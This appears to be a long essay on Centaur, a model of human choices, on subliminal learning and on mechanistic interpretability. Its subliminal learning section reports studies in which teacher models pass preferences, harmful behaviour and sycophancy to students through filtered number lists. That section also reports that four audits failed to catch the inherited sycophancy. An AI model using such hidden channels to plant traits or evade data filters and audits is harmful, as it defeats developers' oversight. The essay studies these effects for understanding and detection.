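The false instruction seems to me the weakest part of this evidence, because the rest of the transcript still shows a participant who often presses I. A person asked to predict her next choice would soon decide that she was ignoring the instruction, and would ignore it too. The result with the string of choices is much harder to explain away. The string contains nothing about trees, gardens or points, yet it was enough for Centaur to beat models that had all of this information. Beating the cognitive models therefore doesn't prove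 that Centaur responds to the features of a task that people respond to.

A defender could say that people do choose out of habit. TU Dresden's *Habit-like repetition influences decisions more than previously thought* (2026) reports a study of nine decision tasks in which past actions affected later decisions more than researchers had assumed. But people also repeat a choice because the same machine keeps paying out. Earlier choices carry information about the next one in both cases, but the person uses them only when choosing out of habit. To separate the two, an experimenter could have people play one machine several times with the payouts hidden, then test whether they prefer it.

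In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the broader programme. Centaur's makers had not responded to Live Science's request for comment when the article was published.

### Letting the model play by itself

In the tests so far, Centaur saw the person's real choices up to each point and predicted only the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show that a very simple rule can do well at this. Suppose a participant plays machine 1 for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same model has to play the game itself, it stays with machine 1 even after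 that machine stops paying.

They therefore had Centaur play, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better of two machines became the worse after 50 trials, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted the next choice less well but switched more convincingly. The choices to be predicted in this game came from a Rescorla-Wagner model, not from people, so the result is weaker evidence about human behaviour. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, often by sticking to a rule that no longer applied.

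The evidence on a third game, the horizon task, conflicts. People explore more in this game when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that when Centaur played it, the model earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues plotted the share of good choices from trial to trial and found that Centaur did not show the human pattern. The two groups measured different things, and Centaur could match people's averages without matching how their choices change over the game. I don't think we can tell from the published results which picture is more accurate.

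In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on Centaur, later compared how people and models go about a task, for instance whether they stay with an option after a win and leave it after a loss. On three tasks, Centaur differed from people by an average of 0.44 standard deviations on such measures, while three leading general-purpose models differed by 1.07 to 1.65. A program trained to tell people from models classified Centaur as human in 44% of runs and the others in at most 20%. So training on human choices brought Centaur's pattern of play closer to the human one. But these are still measures of behaviour, and two different mechanisms can produce the same habit of leaving an option after a loss.

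### Orbits without Newton's law

Nobody knows the true account of human choice, so nobody can check directly whether Centaur has found it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about a model of planetary motion, which Newton's laws have explained since 1687. They used those laws to simulate planets orbiting suns and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the same type of network as Llama, on ten million of these sequences to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

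They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet. According to Newton, this is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been working out its orbits from masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to learn such a simple function of them. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its answers for the rest were poor.

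They then used more examples, from 10,000 solar systems, to look for the law the network was following. They took a program that searches for a short formula to reproduce a set of numbers, and ran it on the network's answers for five different samples. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the same search on a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

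The comparison model had an advantage here. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another. The positions therefore contain very little information about a planet's mass, and even Newton would have had to work out the mass from the example forces. But he would have known that the force on a planet quadruples when its distance from the sun halves, and the network had evidently not learned this.

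Like the model, Kepler predicted orbits well without Newton's law. He used ellipses, decades before Newton, and had no correct account of the force. Vafa and colleagues found a similar result when they used a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello to reconstruct the board. The network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the resulting board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the distinctions its task required and merged many of the others, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated agent needed only to distinguish whether its food was near, far left or far right.

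Centaur's success with new participants is comparable to the network's success with new solar systems. The tests with magic carpets and a third slot machine were harder, but Centaur still only had to predict what the person would choose next. These results don't show that a network trained on prediction can't find a law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in his laws of motion.

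### Parts and activities

Many philosophers of science would say that Centaur does not describe the parts that produce a choice. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. Building on this definition, David Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

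Craver's favourite example is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. From measurements on a fibre held at fixed voltages, they calculated that a pulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. But they warned that this success was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind, since other equations might have fitted as well. Craver agrees, and thinks the full explanation came later, when biologists identified the membrane channels that open and close to let charged atoms through.

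Nobody has shown that Centaur's parts correspond to parts of a person. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did when those people played versions of the spaceship game with a magic-carpet story or an abstract one. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that any system that does the task well will contain information about the task, as the brain does, so the system's activity will help to predict the brain's. This is again the problem of distinguishing the information a system carries from the information it uses, but now it involves two systems.

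Orr and colleagues call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They say a theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, whereas Centaur could presumably learn to fit such data if someone trained it on them. Their title comes from asking what we would conclude if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the type of network or any of 70 billion parameters, and no claim about the mind would be called into question. They also point out that nobody has given people the task in the form Centaur gets. In one experiment, people press a button when they see a certain colour, while Centaur reads a sentence saying that someone pressed it after 753 milliseconds.

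In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that the model lacks the most basic limits on human thought. When they changed experiments in simple ways or gave absurd instructions, it behaved in ways that no person would. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. I find this more damaging than the general complaint about missing parts, because it shows what goes wrong without them. Someone who knows how human memory works can predict what will happen to a person's choices if she has to remember a long number at the same time. Centaur will also give an answer, but there is little reason to trust it unless Psych-101 contains something similar.

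A strict reading of Kaplan and Craver's condition also excludes many of the models that Centaur outperformed. The V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, for example, is not a part of the brain. Craver would call such a model a sketch to be filled in later. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues began to fill this one in during the 1990s, when they found neurons in monkeys whose firing roughly tracks r − V, increasing when a reward is better than expected and decreasing when it is worse. The rule had specified a quantity they could look for. Nobody has yet found such a quantity in Centaur.

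### The case for putting prediction first

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that psychologists had focused so much on explanation that they had intricate theories but very little ability to predict behaviour. A theory may fit the data it came from only because researchers adjusted it to the accidents of one sample, which is called overfitting. Researchers can also overfit without noticing, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Yarkoni and Westfall proposed a remedy from machine learning, which is to test every model on people whose data were not used to build it.

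They also explained why the true model may not predict best. Suppose that twenty traits affect some behaviour and together account for a fifth of the differences between people. A researcher measures all twenty in 50 people and estimates how much each one matters. By the standard formula for normally distributed traits, her squared errors for new people will be almost 40% larger than if she had ignored the traits and guessed the average every time, because her twenty estimates are poor. With 1,000 people, they will be about 18% smaller. So a simpler and less accurate description can predict better when data are scarce. This is a good argument for large samples, but it also means that the model that predicts best isn't necessarily the true one.

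Yarkoni and Westfall still wanted explanations, and they expected that more attention to prediction would eventually lead to better understanding. Yarkoni and Roberta Rocca later wrote in *Putting Psychology to the Test* that psychologists can misread their statistics for an entire career without facing any consequence that corrects them, whereas engineers' bridges fall down when their calculations are wrong. Popov (2023), who studies memory, has a stricter standard. A theory of memory would convince him only if it made precise predictions for individual people in any new memory task, without being refitted to that task.

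By these standards Centaur is an achievement, and its makers claim less for it than some critics suggest. When The New York Times (2025) put the objection to Marcel Binz, he agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. If Centaur predicts the choices in some experiment much better than the best theory does, the theory has missed some regularity in those choices. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told the newspaper that prediction was a distraction here, because the model was not built on a theory of cognition.

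### From a benchmark to a theory

Binz and colleagues tested the benchmark on an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, have each rated both products as good or bad. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a hypothesis from the records: people count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then inspected choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert. This new rule, which people can read and understand, scored 71.7.

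Someone who puts prediction first can already call this progress, since one line of algebra now predicts as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handwritten models. The next steps for improving prediction would be to include more kinds of experiments and people, because Psych-101 leans heavily towards Western, educated participants and leaves out anything that cannot be put into words.

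Someone on Craver's side would want to know whether people really do what the new rule describes, and the rule's good fit is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Following the best expert amounts to weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the first disagreement always decides. Averaging the two equally gives 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. But this is still a weighted sum of the ratings, which is the strategy that Binz and colleagues say people do not follow. They tested a version with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which fall a little less steeply.

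Choices alone may never distinguish a person who mixes two shortcuts from one who weighs and adds with the right weights. Orr and colleagues complain that the comparisons with Centaur left out richer records, such as eye movements. Those could help here, because a person who counts or adds has to look at all eight ratings, while one who follows the best expert can stop as soon as she reaches an expert who prefers one of the products.

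## Number sequences that change a language model's preferences

Psychologists disagree about which parts of its transcripts Centaur uses, but anyone can read the transcripts and see what information is available to it. In July 2025, researchers reported that a language model had acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers in which readers could find no sign of owls.

The researchers fine-tuned the model, which means they took an already trained model and trained it further on a smaller set of examples. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and fine-tuning adjusts its parameters to make the examples more probable. Developers often fine-tune one model on text written by another, after filtering out anything they don't want the first model to learn.

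### A teacher that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They did this in the system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of every conversation. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the prompt about owls, but when they asked it about its favourite animal in fifty different ways, it named owls much more often than before the fine-tuning.

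The researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, because training on any numbers might change a model's answers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls. Only the teacher's prompt differed, so something about the favourite must have passed through the numbers. Code and worked mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. Numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers did too, even though, as Scientific American reports, the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

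The filter relied on an external model of the student, according to which a list of numbers can teach only how to continue such lists and whatever people associate with particular numbers. If that were right, removing the words and the sinister numbers should have left nothing about owls or harm. But the student responded to a difference that was not part of the model.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find it. They asked other language models to classify the lists, and they read many of the lists themselves, without finding any reliable sign of the trait. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time. (So slight a lead can still add up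 over the 10,000 lists that each student trained on.)

The researchers could not repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers that fine-tuning service. With the downloadable model Qwen2.5, they found an even larger effect for some politicians. Donald Trump was named in about 0.06% of a control student model's answers, compared with about 78% for a student of a teacher model that favored him. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

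### Why the starting point matters

Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. In the paper's 2026 version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the condition for passing on a trait is that the two base models are the same or "behaviourally matched". The need for matching base models is evidence against the lists having an ordinary hidden meaning. If a teacher that loved cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, a different model should be able to pick that up too.

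Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher then acquires a trait through training. Training the student for one small enough step on any of the teacher's outputs will move its parameters towards the teacher's or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction, whatever the outputs are about.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the calculation behind it. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and J the rates at which an output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. Training that reduces the squared error moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this is towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ:

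$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away.

With only two parameters, we can check this by hand. Suppose some number-writing output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls changed its parameters by (3, 1), which raised this output by 3 + 2 = 5. Training the student to match that output changes its parameters in proportion to (1, 2). Since 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 is positive, the student moves partly in the owl direction, although it was trained only to match a number. In a student that started with different parameters, the same output might depend on them at rates of 1 and −4. That student would move along (1, −4), which is away from the owl direction because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−4) is negative.

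As Madl points out, the theorem establishes whether a trait can pass from teacher to student, but not how much of it will. It also applies directly only to teachers that acquired their trait by fine-tuning, because it compares parameters, and a teacher with an owl prompt has exactly the same parameters as the untrained student. Cloud and colleagues tested fine-tuned teachers too, but the teachers in the main experiment were prompted.

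It also covers only one step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that Cloud and colleagues had used. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. A teacher learns to recognise digits. A student with the same starting parameters learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognises 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

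The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but 78% of them had a positive component along that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before, so they had isolated what the student used. But they needed labelled digits to calculate the component, which means they had to know the trait before they could find its signal.

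### Looking for the signal

Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that the signal lies in entangled tokens, whose probabilities rise together. A language model computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand internal values, so it can't adjust each probability independently. Making "owl" more probable also makes some unrelated tokens, such as "087", slightly more probable. An owl-loving teacher would therefore write "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

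In a test without any fine-tuning, telling Qwen2.5 that it loved the number 23 raised its probability of choosing cats as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists from teachers that loved that animal. Counting numbers can therefore reveal a teacher's favourite animal if one already knows from the model's own probabilities which numbers to count.

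Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zur and colleagues stopped a teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the effect, even though each number appears as often as before. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

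Schrodi's group traced the signal to a small number of positions in the lists. Suppose a list begins "412, 5". If an owl-loving teacher would continue with a 3 and a cat-loving teacher with a 7, the next digit is a divergence token. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. Someone who has only the lists can't tell these digits from any others, so a researcher has to find them by intervening on the trait, running differently prompted teachers on the same list.

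Blank and colleagues investigated what the student learns from the teacher's number sequences. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of values called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The researchers computed the steering vector that best imitated the effect of a prompt such as "You love cats". When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, the teacher's number sequences transmitted almost none of the preference. The student had learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the student's new preference.

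In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) got a different result with two other models. Their students learned a steering vector if the teacher had been steered with one, but not if it had been prompted instead. The results may differ partly because Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector made by asking the model to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the vector that the animal-loving prompt produces.

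Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in the other. Noise should have obscured any faint meaning in the lists, so this increase suggests that the signal depends instead on accidental connections inside the model, which teacher and student share and which noise adds to.

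Researchers can exploit such connections without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They used the model itself to calculate how much training on each number would push it towards naming an animal such as the elephant. They then trained a new student on the same lists but skipped selected numbers, and its favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained the same way from different random starting points.

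What passes from teacher to student is also less clear than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on lists from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). So the lists seem to have conveyed the topic of cats rather than a liking for them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers named as their favourite in 65% of answers and students of crimson-hating teachers in 3%.

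### Adapters, rank and the prompt

Most of these students were not fine-tuned in full. Their trainers left the original parameters alone and trained a small addition called an adapter, as Centaur's makers did. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a table of parameters W₀ with

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it limits how many independent directions the change can have. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million parameters, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000.

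Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models at many LoRA ranks. The effect grew with rank up to 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, then shrank, and it vanished under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of adapters.

They also found that it depended on the prompt. Qwen normally runs with a short system prompt that gives its name and maker. The original experiments had used this prompt both in training and when asking about animals. Nief and colleagues varied it for students of a wolf-loving teacher. Without any adapter, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With rank-32 adapters, the figures were:

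| Prompt during training | Asked with Qwen prompt | Asked with no prompt | Asked with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves in half of its answers when given that prompt, but in only 12.9% when given no prompt. The training may explain little of even that small rise, because students trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same without a prompt. In further tests with cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect returned when they switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt. Very little of the effect returned when they switched it on everywhere except at that word.

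*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the result about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transmission no longer rose with rank, and the lowest ranks transmitted the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one. With 500,000 lists, students of every rank and fully fine-tuned students acquired a strong preference for cats.

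High-rank students trained forty times on the same 10,000 lists acquired less of the preference than those trained twice on 25,800 lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a high-rank student has enough adjustable parameters to memorise a small set of lists. Memorising gets harder with each new list, while one simple change to the student, which happens to include a preference for cats, helps with all of them.

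The effect is therefore not a by-product of adapters. Feng and colleagues did not test the earlier finding that it depends on the prompt, because they always asked their questions with the prompt used in training. Their results weaken Blank and colleagues' finding that a trait does not pass to Qwen if its steering vector cannot change the model's favourite animal. Frogs and rabbits had been two such cases, but Feng and colleagues got both to pass at rank 1, though with one run each. Their results also show that a shared base model matters a great deal but is not strictly necessary. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, a student based on Llama named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in a thousand, while a Qwen student did so in 57–80%. Ministral might also respond under other settings, since van der Weijden and colleagues trained all their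 students with rank-8 adapters.

### Could outsiders have named it?

No number in the lists means "owl". Which numbers push a student model towards owls depends on accidents in one model's parameters, so a filter that worked for one model would miss the signal in another. Nobody could have worked out what to remove by looking only at the numbers, and in that sense outsiders could not pick out the information.

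But someone who has a particular model can still describe a signal that depends on it. Researchers with access to the models found the positions where teachers diverge, and they calculated how strongly individual numbers would influence a student. The student is also finite, and all its parameters are recorded. The owl signal therefore looks like something outsiders had overlooked, and they took about a year to find much of it. It gives little support to the idea that a system can use information that no finite description could pick out.

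Researchers have been better at locating the signal than at identifying what it is. The rival accounts may partly describe the same thing at different stages, since divergence tokens are places in the text and a steering vector is a change in the student model. Madl argues that no single carrier exists and that the route depends on the trait and the set-up. If that is right, the list of variables will have several entries but still be finite.

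Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect without looking inside a model. They compared students whose teachers had a favourite with students whose teachers did not, and the difference showed that something was passing from teacher to student before anyone knew what it was. Clever Hans's failures when nobody present knew the answer similarly showed that he was getting information from people. To locate what was passing between the models, researchers needed access to the models' probabilities, and then to their activations and parameters. Questioning a student from outside also reveals only the traits that somebody thinks to ask about. Amjith and colleagues avoided this limit by translating the changes in a student's parameters into words, which let them identify the trait of nearly every student.

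Students can also acquire habits that are harder to put into one word than a preference for an animal or colour. Madl trained students to acquire a teacher's habit of agreeing with users' false statements, after removing the words that mark agreement or correction from the training signal. The students picked up about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and none of the four audits he tried detected it.

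## Reading a language model from inside

A language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has both can run the model on any text and get its response, apart from rounding differences and the random draw that chooses each token. The program and weights are therefore a finite description of everything the model responds to. Moore's theorem is no obstacle here, because the observer can see inside the model and in effect has its whole machine table.

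But the weights don't identify separate pieces of information. Centaur has about 70 billion weights, and none is labelled "payout" or "previous choice". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point formally. By its definition, any part of a network is a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of an animal's body but might still be unable to say how the animal finds its food. Similarly, a perfect simulation of the MOS 6502 chip doesn't show how the chip computes.

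We can also use the weights to predict a model's behavior without being able to explain it. Running the model shows what it will do with a prompt nobody has tried, or what it would do if somebody changed one of its neurons. An explanation would have to state, in terms a person can follow, which information made the difference. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such statements.

### Splitting activity into features

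A language model updates its activations, often several thousand numbers for each token, in a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The other main kind, multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, use artificial neurons to process each token separately.

Individual neurons are a poor choice of variables because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives one likely reason, known as superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

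Two neurons can represent three concepts. In a plane whose axes are the two neurons' activities, each concept is an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. If one concept is present, measuring the activity along its own arrow gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −½. A rule that ignores negative values picks out the right concept. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activity looks the same as if none were. The method therefore works only when few concepts are present at a time.

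A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

$$f=\phi(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Df+c$$

W, b, D and c are numbers learned in training, and φ sets weak features to zero. A typical training procedure minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

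The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one token. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and try to name what the passages have in common. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transcoder, which works similarly but rebuilds an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

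Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Many features have sensible names, but the names can be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature that they had taken for "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

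It's also unclear how finely to divide the list. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" comes next. Larger sets of features divide such contexts even more finely. The number of separate pieces of information the model seems to use therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher allows.

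### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how they lead to an answer. For that, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the influences between features for one particular prompt. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is how active s is, and w is the strength of its connection to t. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 0.6. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. (This simple addition is possible because the researchers hold some parts of the model fixed, including the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on.) The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the weaker ones, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

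Haiku correctly continues "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together often enough in its training data for it to link them directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for this prompt in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Both groups then feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the direct link as well.

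The graph describes the transcoders that stand in for Haiku's layers, and Haiku itself might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas activity with California activity recorded from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

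The researchers had steered the answer to a wrong value of their choice, as Pfungst did when he made Hans tap 14. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the information that Dallas is in Texas, rather than merely carrying it. The explanation identifies a factor and correctly predicts what happens when that factor changes.

### How much the descriptions leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

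One measure of the gap is how much of the activity the features fail to rebuild. Two 2026 papers give comparable figures for transformers that don't process ordinary language. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* covers a chess-playing model, and *TRAIL-UKB* covers a small model of patients' disease histories.

| Model | Activity left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | about 11.5% |
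| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Chess player | under 40% in every layer |
| Disease-history model | under 0.3% |

The disease model has only 2.2 million weights, and the sparse autoencoders used on it copy the activity at one point while the original network still does the computing. Transcoders must reproduce the computation itself, which is harder. The last row therefore doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved for language models.

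Another way to test the replacement is to put it in the model and see whether the model still behaves the same. In the disease model, about 98% of the top predictions stayed the same. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer language model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The figure is lower partly because they left out easy cases, in which the original gave its top token a probability above 80%, and partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

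For individual prompts, they add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which influence the answer but are themselves unexplained. In the 18-layer model, they could trace about 61% of the influence on the answer back to words in the prompt, and the rest started in error nodes. With one request for malicious code, written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the activity on the scrambled words was in error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

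Some failures don't show up in these percentages. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because it was the correct option, but not how Haiku recognised the correct option. That happens in the attention patterns the method holds fixed. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover how features produce those patterns.

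The percentage of activity left unexplained measures information the model carries, and the model may not use all of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a direction in one model's activity that varies a great deal, though scrambling it after the first token barely changes the output. An autoencoder that has to rebuild all the activity will still use features to represent that direction.

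*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. The researchers kept only a small selection of the model's own neurons and trained a simple correction to their combined output. This rebuilt the activity much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders capture therefore makes no difference to behaviour. So Haiku's missing 21.7% could contain very little that the model uses or something crucial, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

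### Many explanations of one small network

A description that leaves nothing out and passes every test might still have rivals that pass the same tests. To find out how many, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check the candidates one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

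They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, they looked for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then worked out what each neuron in the circuit computes. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, a circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

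One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. If we count any activity above 0.25 as "yes", the neuron computes "at least one input is on". If we count only activity above 0.75 as "yes", it computes "both inputs are on". Both interpretations fit every observation of the neuron.

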